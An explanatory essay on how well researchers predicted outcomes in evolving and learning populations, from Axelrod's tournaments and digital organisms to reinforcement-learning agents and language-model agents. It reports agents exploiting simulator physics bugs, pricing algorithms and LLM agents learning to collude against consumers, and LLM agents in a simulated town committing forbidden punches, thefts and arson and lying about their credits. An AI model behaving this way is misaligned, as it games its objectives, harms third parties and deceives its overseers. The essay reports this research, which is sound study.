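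*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) adds a task. Its programs also begin as random bytes on a grid, and each niche has its own polynomial to compute. The system checks the answers and lets programs that give correct ones interact more often, but it never copies a program. Over a million epochs, replication and problem-solving consistently emerged together. This happens because replicators overwrite any program that can't replicate, however good it is at the task, and the replicators that solve the task get more chances to spread. A researcher could have predicted from this that lineages with both abilities would win if they ever appeared, but not how long random bytes would take to produce one. The experimenters chose the polynomials, which range from linear to cubic, so a population that solves them all has nothing further to evolve towards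 unless someone sets it a harder problem or the programs begin to create problems for one another, as Tierra's parasites did.

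## How did predictions fare when they were fixed before the run?

Most of the expectations described so far come from people who wrote them down after learning the result. Strategy tournaments give better evidence because contestants submit their programs before anyone runs them, so each entry shows what a contestant thought would succeed. A theory published before the experiment can also fix a prediction in advance. Neither is a sealed forecast (a prediction recorded with its scoring rule before the run), a method that comes up later with populations of language-model agents. Unlike expert surveys, the tournaments also didn't ask for probabilities.

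### Axelrod's tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, yet two defectors score less than two cooperators. If the same players meet repeatedly and don't know when the game will end, a player can score more overall by cooperating, because each can respond to what the other did earlier.

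For a tournament described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod invited game theorists from economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He ran the 14 entries and a program that moved at random against one another. Anatol Rapoport won with tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. It was the simplest entry, and Axelrod reports "considerable surprise", though perhaps he had less reason for it because tit for tat had already done well in a preliminary tournament.

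Axelrod then looked for programs that would have beaten tit for tat in the tournament, and found three. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to prospective contestants as a sample of how to format an entry, so any of them could have won by submitting it. Another was Look Ahead, which had won the preliminary tournament whose report he used to recruit contestants. The third was a variant of an entry called Downing, which chose its moves by estimating how its opponent responded to them. Downing started from the assumption that opponents were unresponsive, and it finished tenth. It would have won by a large margin if it had started from the opposite assumption.

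Axelrod concluded that the experts had made systematic errors by defecting without provocation, forgiving too little and being too pessimistic about how the other side would respond. He reached this conclusion after seeing the scores, and it applied to one small field of programs, but he then tested it in a second tournament.

This time he received 62 entries from six countries. The contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors in eight disciplines, and all had his report on the first round. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a final defection, and a game had about an even chance of lasting more than 200 moves. Tit for tat won again. Only Rapoport entered it, although the rules allowed people to submit someone else's program. The professors did not do significantly better than the other contestants.

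The first report, read as a forecast of the second round, was half right. Programs that never defected first did well again, taking 14 of the top 15 places and only one of the bottom 15. The correlation between this property and a program's score was 0.58. But the advice to be more forgiving than tit for tat did badly. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came 24th. Two people entered revised versions of Downing, and both programs finished in the bottom half.

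An entry called Tester shows what went wrong. It defects on the first move. If the opponent ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. Because it never defects twice in a row, tit for two tats never retaliates, and its score alternates between 0 and 3 points a move, an average of 1.5. Tit for tat retaliates on the second move, after which both programs cooperate and get 3 points a move.

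In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), his article on the second round, Axelrod points out that the entrants could draw lessons from the first. Some concluded that it pays to be forgiving, and others that it pays to exploit people who have concluded this. The exploiters did not do very well either (Tester came 46th), but they lowered the scores of the forgiving programs. The report on the first round had described its contestants correctly, but its advice became obsolete partly because the second group had read it and behaved differently.

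Axelrod also checked whether tit for tat's success depended on the particular mix of entries. He constructed six hypothetical tournaments with very different proportions of each type of program, and tit for tat won five and came second in the other. He also simulated future rounds in which a program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. Programs from the bottom third had almost vanished after 50 generations. Programs that had scored well by exploiting weak ones then declined too, while tit for tat's share kept growing.

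All these checks reuse strategies that people had entered by 1980, so they can't show how tit for tat would do against better ones. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) entered the original strategies in a far larger tournament. The best original entry came 16th. Researchers had trained almost all of the 15 strategies above it by reinforcement learning. Knight and colleagues write that tit for tat "unsurprisingly" did not win, though many readers of Axelrod's book would probably have expected it to.

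### Strategies that nobody entered

Three decades after the tournaments, Press and Dyson (2012) found a class of strategies that no one seems to have described before. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, they consider a player X who remembers only the previous move. X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that move. They prove that her opponent Y gains no advantage from having a longer memory.

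They then write both players' long-run average scores, s_X and s_Y, in terms of determinants of a 4 × 4 table of numbers. X's probabilities alone fix one column of this table. Another column contains whatever combination of the payoffs one is interested in. A determinant is zero whenever two of its columns are equal, so if X chooses her probabilities to make these two columns match, the scores must satisfy

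αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0

whatever Y does. X can choose the constants α, β and γ within certain limits. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies.

With one such strategy, X can set Y's score by herself. If Y cooperated on the last move, X cooperates with probability 2/3. If both defected, X cooperates with probability 1/3, and if only Y defected, X never cooperates. By Press and Dyson's formula, Y then averages exactly 2 points. For example, if Y always cooperates, X cooperates two thirds of the time, and Y averages 2/3 × 3 = 2. If Y always defects, X ends up cooperating a quarter of the time, and Y averages 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2.

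X can also extort Y by making her gain above the 1 point for mutual defection a fixed multiple of his. If the multiple is three, Y does best by always cooperating, which gives him 1.91 points per move and X 3.73. Tit for tat is the case where the multiple is one, so both players get the same score.

Press and Dyson remark that it would be surprising if such a well-studied game still had an important mathematical property that nobody had described. Their proof uses linear algebra that game theorists already knew in 1980, so someone could have found these strategies before the first tournament. The tournaments could only show how the submitted programs compared with one another.

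The discovery applies less to populations than its title suggests. Press and Dyson use "evolutionary opponent" to mean a player who keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own score while X keeps hers fixed. In a population, extortioners also meet one another. Each then demands three times the other's gain, which is possible only if neither gains anything above 1 point per move, while two tit-for-tat players get 3 each. A reply, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), argues that such strategies do not last in evolving populations. Extortioners that could recognise one another would avoid the problem, but only until their opponents evolved to defeat the recognition. Tit for tat, by contrast, can't outscore any opponent in a single game, because it never defects more often than its opponent, but it won two tournaments.

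### A tournament about copying

Researchers who study culture have long asked when individuals do better by copying others than by learning for themselves. Much of their theory predicted that a population would settle into a mixture in which both work equally well. When copiers are rare, they benefit from what others have learned. As they become common, fewer individuals check the environment, and more of what the copiers pick up is out of date.

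Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, organised a tournament on this question, with a first prize of €10,000. Each simulated agent could perform any of 100 behaviours that it knew, and each behaviour had its own payoff, which could change at any time. Most payoffs were low and a few were high. In every round an agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate: learn a new behaviour at random, with its exact payoff.
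- Observe: copy a behaviour that another agent is performing, with possible errors in both the behaviour and its payoff.
- Exploit: perform a known behaviour and collect the payoff.

Agents died at random. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of a run.

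The organisers received 104 entries. The winner, discountmachine by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, did almost all its learning by copying. It gave less weight to old information, especially when payoffs were changing quickly. The runner-up also relied almost entirely on copying, even though copying used up a turn just as innovating did, and agents learned no new behaviour from 53% of Observe moves in the first stage. When Rendell and colleagues altered discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

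Copying works here because agents usually perform the best behaviour they know, so a copier gets a behaviour that somebody has already selected, while an innovator gets a random one. When the researchers removed this selection from their simulation, copiers did poorly. The tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution, so if the average payoff is 1, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five about 2.3. A contestant could easily have calculated these figures beforehand, but they don't show how much of the advantage would remain with errors and changing payoffs.

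Rendell and colleagues write that neither they nor their committee of experts anticipated the result, but they published this statement with the result and give no earlier record of what each person expected. The entries are better evidence because contestants submitted them before the first run. They varied widely in how much they relied on copying, so most contestants evidently did not foresee that almost pure copying would win.

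The older theory was right that copiers need innovators. Discountmachine and similar strategies depended on others to discover new behaviours, or on copying errors that introduced them. Strategies that did well in the tournament also tended to produce low average payoffs when everybody used them. But the theorists wrongly expected the copiers' need for innovators to protect the innovators from being driven out.

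*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up tournament in which contestants could use this lesson. The tournament added a fourth move, Refine, which improves a behaviour the agent already knows. Among the 51 entries, those that did more of their learning by copying again scored higher. Refining generally gave agents no advantage, even though refined behaviours had higher payoffs, because copiers could acquire an improved behaviour without spending time improving it. Cownden and Lillicrap won again. Two wins in different games suggest that they understood these populations better than most of their rivals, but they may just be better programmers.

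### Why an entry is an imperfect forecast

Understanding is hard to separate from programming skill in any tournament. A contestant may correctly expect forgiving strategies to win but write a poor one. Several of Axelrod's contestants sensibly tried to improve on tit for tat by making it give up on random or very uncooperative opponents, but none of their versions beat the original.

We also can't tell from an entry how confident its author was. Someone who gives her program a 5% chance of winning against 61 others may be right to enter it, and its defeat would not show that she had misjudged anything. A prize for first place also encourages contestants to gamble on an unusual program that will probably fail but could win, rather than submit a solid one that will probably come tenth. This might partly explain why only Rapoport entered tit for tat in the second round.

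Success in a tournament also depends on what the other contestants submit, so a bad result may come from misjudging the game or from misjudging the other contestants. The original Downing is unusually informative because its code contained an explicit assumption about how opponents would behave. Axelrod could change that assumption, rerun the tournament and measure how much the mistake had hurt the program's score. In most programs the author's assumptions are harder to see, and even Downing's author may have chosen a starting value for convenience, without believing it was accurate.

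### Survival of the flattest

Theories make more explicit predictions than tournament entries do. One example is quasispecies theory, which Manfred Eigen proposed in 1971 to describe molecules that copy themselves with frequent errors. It predicts that the organism that copies itself fastest can lose to a slower one if mutations are common enough.

To see why, suppose one type of organism makes 1.5 copies in the time its rival makes one, but 80% of mutations ruin a copy of the fast type and only 30% ruin a copy of the slow type. If each copy receives U mutations on average, a fraction e^(−0.8U) of the fast type's copies and e^(−0.3U) of the slow type's copies still work. At U = 0.2, the fast type produces 1.28 working copies while the slow type produces 0.94. At U = 2, the fast type produces only 0.30 while the slow type produces 0.55, so the slow type wins. The slow type overtakes the fast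 type at U ≈ 0.81, where 1.5e^(−0.8U) = e^(−0.3U).

Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where nearby points represent similar genomes. The fast type sits on a tall, narrow peak, so most mutations sharply reduce its offspring's fitness. The slow type sits on a lower but flatter peak, which is why Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and their colleagues called the effect "survival of the flattest".

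The researchers tested the prediction in 2001 with digital organisms. According to Caltech's announcement, they started from 40 different ancestors and let two populations evolve from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the winner from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the winner from the high-mutation population. The researchers then had the two winners in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The slower organism won in all 12 pairs once the mutation rate was high enough.

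Here the prediction came first, since the theory was 30 years old, but the theory's publication date doesn't show when Wilke's team chose the details of the test, such as the cut-off of 1.5. Later descriptions of the experiment differ. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, treat it as a test of a known prediction, while *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) cites it as an example of digital experiments that pointed to "undiscovered effects in evolutionary theory". A reader who knew only the 2013 description would think the result had surprised theorists.

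The theory predicted that the winner would change, but not the mutation rate at which this would happen. In Wilke's experiment this critical rate varied from 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per genome. Comas and colleagues repeated the competitions and confirmed the basic result under the original conditions. They then varied the random priorities that the software assigns to the organisms at the start, which Wilke's team had held fixed for each pair. This raised the average critical rate from about 1.4 to about 2.0. For one pair the rate rose from 1.25 to 3, for another it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and a third no longer showed a clear pattern. Comas and colleagues found no general effect of population size on the critical rate, but a later paper, *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, reports a strong one.

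An experimenter could try to predict the critical rate by mutating each organism many times and measuring what fraction of its copies still work. In the simple example above, those two fractions and the two copying speeds are enough to predict it. But the starting priorities had large effects, so the real competitions clearly depend on more than these four numbers.

The effect also has limits. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat populations on flat ones in every competition but one, although both types copied themselves at similar rates. In the exception, the mutation rate was close to the level at which the steep population could no longer preserve its genetic information. A forecast about "high" mutation rates is therefore hard to refute unless it specifies what rate is high for the organisms in question.

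The theory could also become impossible to refute, depending on how fitness is defined. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that tolerance of mutations is one component of fitness, so the flattest organism at a high mutation rate is the fittest. The definition is reasonable, but under it whichever organism won would count as the fittest. Wilke's team avoided this problem by measuring copying speed separately, before the competitions.

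### Hamilton's rule in simulated robots

William Hamilton published a more exact prediction in 1964. He wanted to explain how a behaviour can spread when it helps others at a cost to the individual. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the relatives it benefits. Hamilton's rule states that altruism increases when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipients and r is their genetic relatedness. If helping costs 1 point and gives the others 4, it should spread when r is above 1/4. Among unrelated individuals it should disappear however large the benefit.

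Biologists can rarely measure the b and c of Hamilton's rule in living animals, but they can set both in a simulation. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot. One of its outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item, worth c, or gave it up so that the other seven could divide a reward worth b.

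The researchers set relatedness by putting clones in the same group. A group with seven copies of one robot and one copy of another contains 28 pairs, of which 21 are pairs of clones, so relatedness (r) is 21/28, or 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations, starting from random networks.

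Altruism spread wherever r was greater than c/b and fell to a low level wherever r was smaller. Unrelated robots kept almost all their food even when sharing would have given the others 100 times as much as the sharer lost. The rule favours neither behaviour when r equals c/b. In populations where this was the case, robots shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but the level of sharing came to vary much more between populations than it did when r was above or below c/b.

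This is an impressive record for a formula that was 47 years old. Hamilton could not have fitted it to these robots, and the researchers could use it to predict the result of each combination before they ran it. In four combinations r equalled c/b. For the other 21, assigning a 95% probability to the direction of change given by the rule would have earned a Brier score of 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But researchers can still choose a simulation in which an old formula is likely to work.

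The rule's chance of working depended on which of its assumptions the simulation met. Some derivations assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. Neither was true of the robots. In one test, 40% of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and a mutation's effect often depended on the robot's other genes. The rule held even though these violations could have made it fail. But the test left out one of the most common complications. Waibel and colleagues fixed the value of a shared item in advance, so it stayed the same however many other robots were sharing. They point out that in nature the benefits of helping often depend on what others do, and that this is one of the main reasons biologists can't measure them reliably.

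The qualitative pattern has appeared in other robot simulations too. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a related experiment by the same team in which some food items were too heavy for one robot to push. Related robots evolved to move these together, while unrelated robots pushed the small items that benefited them individually. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares pairs of clones with pairs of unrelated robots, in ten simulations each. The clones evolved to help each other. The unrelated robots evolved to avoid helping, so they helped less often than they would have by accident if they had been unable to see their partners.

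Hamilton's rule applies to robots as well as insects because it does not depend on the details of wheels, sensors or neural networks. For the same reason, Waibel and colleagues could not use it to predict how their robots would find food, how many generations altruism would take to spread, or which way any one population would drift when r equalled c/b.

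## What did researchers foresee in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

The value of a shared food item stayed fixed throughout Waibel's robot experiment, but when several reinforcement learners train together, the value of an action changes as the other agents learn. Suppose one agent learns to hide behind a box. Its opponent, which used to score by wandering around and looking, now has to find a way past the box. If it finds one, hiding behind a box stops working, and the first agent has to try something else. Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum, because each agent's new strategy gives the others a new problem to learn from. A forecaster who misses one step will probably also miss the later steps that depend on it.

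### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI produced a well-known example in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each step, the hiders gain a point if no seeker can see any of them and lose a point otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite score. The arena contains three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls in random places. Agents can move, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. Agents earn nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

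Six stages followed. The table combines accounts from the paper and *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, for which Quanta Magazine interviewed Bowen Baker, one of the designers.

| New strategy | Games played by then | What the team says it expected |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | Early in training | Predicted it |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million | Predicted it |
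| Seekers climb ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million | Was not surprised |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million | Thought this would be the last stage |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | 380–390 million | Was surprised |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million | Had not expected any further stage |

The team called the fifth strategy box surfing. A seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and moves across the arena on top of it. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told Quanta Magazine.

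Baker and colleagues published their expectations together with their results, so hindsight may have affected how they described those expectations. It is more likely to have affected their claim that the first four stages surprised nobody than their admission that they expected the fourth to be the last.

Box surfing works because the researchers' movement action lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the floor. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on takes the box along when it moves, which a person standing on a crate can't do. The team mainly misjudged what its own program allowed, and OpenAI's announcement describes some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported". A one-minute test of what happens when an agent grabs the box beneath it would have shown this without any training. The last two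 stages therefore contain only one real surprise, which is that surfing was possible. Once seekers can surf, it is easy to see why they would, and the hiders respond by locking the boxes, as they had already done with the ramps.

The agents also exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulator, and some hiders ran away from the arena behind a shield of boxes. This general kind of exploit was foreseeable by 2019, because Lehman and colleagues had already collected many anecdotes about evolved creatures that did similar things. Baker and colleagues cite that collection.

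In one variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around as much of it as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers write that this was "completely surprising to us", although it relied only on ordinary pushing. In another variant, hiders built a fort around a small food area but ignored the food when the area was somewhat larger. If the researchers already had that result, they had some reason to doubt that a large fort would appear.

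The main results come from three training runs with different random seeds. The number of stages depended on the set-up. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had only one agent and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, the sequence ended after four stages, or after two if each team had only one agent. Agents trained on too few examples at a time never reached ramp defence. The team's original forecast of four stages would have been correct without walls, or if training had stopped at 300 million games, so a forecast of this kind needs to specify the set-up and the length of training.

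In the paper, the team also predicts that the game in its current form will probably not go beyond six stages. The team had already been wrong once about which stage would be the last, and it gives no new method for telling. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, asked Quanta Magazine whether the result was surprising after what AI teams had done in the video games Dota and StarCraft. He might well have predicted that the agents would find some inventive strategy, but not necessarily box surfing.

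### Scarcity, patience and network size

OpenAI's team had only its intuitions about what the agents would do, but other researchers built games for which they could already draw a prediction from social science. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player usually cooperates or defects by making a single choice. People in real life have to learn how to cooperate or defect, and one may be harder to learn than the other.

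In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the victim from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. Either can catch it alone, but both get a larger reward if they are close together when it is caught.

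The researchers wanted to test whether scarcity would produce conflict in Gathering, and it did. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the victim for longer. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a wider capture area led to more joint hunting, "as expected". These predictions were about the direction of each effect and were fairly easy to make, since each change makes one of the behaviours more rewarding.

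The effect of giving agents larger neural networks was harder to predict. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the harder skill in each game needs the larger network. In Gathering, that skill is aiming at a moving rival, whereas peaceful agents can mostly ignore each other. In Wolfpack, it is coordinating the hunt.

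The standard theory could not have predicted this difference between the two games. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents under conditions that favoured cooperation and others under conditions that favoured defection, then matched them against each other and put the average scores into a two-by-two table. Both games produced tables with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, so a theorist who saw only the tables would expect the same behaviour in both. Considering which skill was harder to learn could have predicted the difference, but Leibo and colleagues give this explanation alongside the result and don't report whether anyone thought of it beforehand.

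Agents that cared more about future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, firing the beam takes time now but brings extra apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. Readers of Axelrod might have expected patience to reduce defection, because in his tournaments the prospect of future rounds is what makes cooperation worthwhile. Predicting the effect of patience therefore requires first working out which behaviour brings more reward later.

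### Apples and bananas

Economics makes more detailed predictions. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the textbook account of supply and demand on agents that began with no knowledge of trade. Half of them were Apple Farmers, who harvested apples easily and bananas with difficulty but got 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. For Banana Farmers, both the difficulty and the rewards were reversed. An agent could offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other, and the environment swapped the fruit whenever two nearby agents made compatible offers.

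The researchers chose the rewards so that both sides gained from trade at every price the game allowed, from three apples for one banana to one apple for three bananas. The rules therefore did not determine the price. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, the population settled on equal exchange. When apple trees were twice as common, it settled on three apples for two bananas. Across a wide range of tree numbers, apples were more expensive when they were scarcer, as textbook economics predicts. In larger worlds with apples in one region and bananas in another, local prices differed, and some agents became merchants who carried fruit between regions.

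The researchers then also increased demand by multiplying the Banana Farmers' reward for eating apples by up to five. They had predicted that Banana Farmers would compete by offering more bananas per apple. Higher rewards changed neither the price nor the number of apples the agents produced. Lower rewards reduced the price but had no effect on production. Johanson and colleagues call the supply and demand experiments as a whole "a partial success".

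The range of allowed prices may explain part of the failure. At the normal reward, a Banana Farmer who traded three bananas for one apple gave up food worth 3 points and got food worth 8. That was already the highest price in the game, so a reward of 40 could not make any further trade worthwhile. It could still have encouraged farmers to outbid one another, and the researchers were surprised that it didn't. But the reward table gave reason beforehand to trust the prediction about higher rewards less than the one about scarce trees.

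Textbook economics also assumes that people know how to trade. These agents learned to trade only when the environment made the swap for them. When they had to drop fruit on the ground or give it away and hope for something in return, they never learned to trade properly. Economic theory predicted the direction of price changes well among agents that already traded, but it could not predict whether agents would start trading. Each point on the supply and demand curves comes from a single population, so readers can't tell how much a replicate would have differed.

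### Would pricing algorithms collude?

Companies increasingly let software set their prices, and economists have argued for a decade about whether such programs could learn to keep prices high together. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to around 2015. Salcedo argued that year that optimised algorithms would inevitably collude, but his proof assumed that each program could periodically read its rivals' code while the rivals stayed unchanged. Other economists, including Schwalbe in 2018, were sceptical.

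The sceptics had good reasons. No theorem guaranteed that several learning programs would reach stable prices, let alone high ones. In early laboratory experiments, two human sellers often colluded without talking, but three rarely did and four almost never. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, simulated sellers charged high prices even when they had no memory. A seller with no memory can't punish a rival for undercutting it, so those high prices may have been mistakes rather than collusion.

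The distinction matters because economists use "collusion" for more than high prices. Each firm must keep its price up because it would lose by cutting it, since the others would retaliate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, therefore examined the strategies as well as the prices. They simulated two firms that choose among 15 prices in every period and remember only the last pair of prices. Each firm's program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every combination of remembered prices and next price, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period it revises one entry:

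new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to the future. This method is called Q-learning. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. It explores less over time.

The researchers measured success as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

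which is 0 under normal competition and 1 under perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and Δ came out between 70% and 90% over the whole range. In the combination they studied most closely it averaged 85%. They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and the two gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The programs had learned to punish, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate.

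Anyone who thought that independent learners could not collude even in a simple simulated market was wrong. Theory still largely predicted what would make collusion harder. When the programs gave less weight to the future, Δ fell from over 80% to 16%, as theory predicts, because future punishment then matters less. Patience helps the agents cooperate here, unlike in Gathering. When the weight fell further, Δ unexpectedly rose a little. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing this weight also changed how fast the programs effectively learned. Δ fell to 64% with three firms and was still 56% with four. The direction matches theory, but a forecaster who relied on the early experiments with people would have expected much lower figures.

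The 1,000 repeats of the main experiment produced similar profits but different pricing patterns. The standard deviation of Δ was about 11 percentage points. In 28% of the repeats both firms settled on the same constant price, and in 37% they settled on different constant prices. The rest ended in price cycles, mostly two periods long. The exact form of the punishments also varied. An economist could use these results to predict roughly how profitable the next pair of programs would be, but not which prices they would charge.

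### Learning time

The most serious objection was that the programs learned too slowly. At a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Q-learning is slow because it updates one entry in its table at a time and has to visit each entry repeatedly. Exploration also delays learning. A rival that picks prices at random doesn't punish anyone, so a program can't learn to avoid punishment until its rival has mostly stopped exploring.

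Calvano and colleagues speculated in print that more sophisticated algorithms might learn to collude faster. Years later, Frick (2026) tested this conjecture in the same kind of market in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. He used a newer method that represents prices as a continuous range, so a program that learns something about one price also learns about similar ones. His programs could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly changes, so the conjecture was right about speed. But the programs did not collude reliably. They punished price cuts strongly enough to make them unprofitable in only 36% of the cases he tested, although the gain from a price cut in the other cases was usually only a few hundredths of a percent.

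Frick describes a study of real markets, in which Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had adopted pricing software. Margins did not change significantly where only one station had adopted it. The rise took a couple of years, far less time than Q-learning would need. This fits the idea that programs learn to collude, but firms seldom disclose how their software works, so it may have raised prices in some other way.

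Recent research has made it clearer that pricing programs can exceed competitive prices in more than one way. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler programs, which estimate demand from an incorrect model and then choose the best price under that model, can do so without punishing anyone. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys families of algorithms that provably reach competitive prices and contrasts them with others that tend to exceed those prices, either because they learn something like tit for tat or because of statistical errors. Whether learning programs will collude depends on the algorithm, so a forecaster first needs to know which one the firms use.

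Some economists expect pricing software to make collusion harder. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes theoretical models in which better demand forecasts encourage firms to cheat on a cartel, because they can tell when undercutting the others would be most profitable. Most of the research can't show what happens in larger markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that it has concentrated on markets with two firms, while theory and laboratory experiments both suggest that collusion is harder with more.

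Language models weaken the objection about learning time, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied pricing agents built on them in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to know whether collusion would also appear in systems that avoid Q-learning's long training and its risk of being exploited by competitors. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that they found such agents can collude without being told to and without communicating directly.

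*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* reports an experiment in which language-model agents, acting as firms, chose how much of each of several products to sell. The agents divided the market between them. An economist who had followed the earlier simulations could reasonably have expected the agents to find some way to avoid competing, but each firm in those simulations sold a single product, so the firms could not have divided up the products.

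## Can populations of language-model agents be predicted?

The pricing agents in those experiments did little more than choose prices or quantities. In 2026 the company Emergence AI placed language-model agents in simulated towns where they could do far more, and the towns turned out so differently that they made headlines. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. All five had the same map of more than 40 places, the same rules and the same ten roles, such as explorer, risk researcher and conflict mediator. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

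The agents acted only by calling tools, of which they had more than 120. They could send messages, publish blog posts, and propose laws, which needed 70% approval to pass. They could also punch one another, steal credits, and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. Each agent's energy ran down constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. To earn more credits, agents presented their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant.

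| Model running the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Agents voted on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising when the run ended |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | Crime rose steeply, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents died within about four days |
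| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents died within seven days because they neglected to keep themselves alive |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's announcement. The paper's counts for individual agents in the mixed town add up to only 237.

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, Fortune, 2026) called Claude the safest of the models. That is true by the company's definition of crime, which covered only successful punches, thefts and arson. The researchers also used an automated classifier to flag lies, then checked its findings against the town's records. The Claude town had 18 confirmed cases of agents claiming to have no credits when they still had some, more than any other town. In the mixed town, the researchers could confirm only 12 of the 28 flagged lies, and some of the others were true reports of thefts and fires. Anyone forecasting which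 town will behave best therefore has to choose the measure, and how to check it, before the run.

### What could a forecaster have said about the towns?

Akkil and colleagues report no predictions of their own about how the towns would differ. Emergence AI writes that agents tried to interact with other simulated worlds in ways "we had not explicitly anticipated", but does not say what the team did anticipate. The only forecasts recorded in the paper come from a Claude agent in the mixed town. On day 12, it published a statistical analysis of its neighbours' behaviour with four predictions, giving a probability for each so that they could be scored later.

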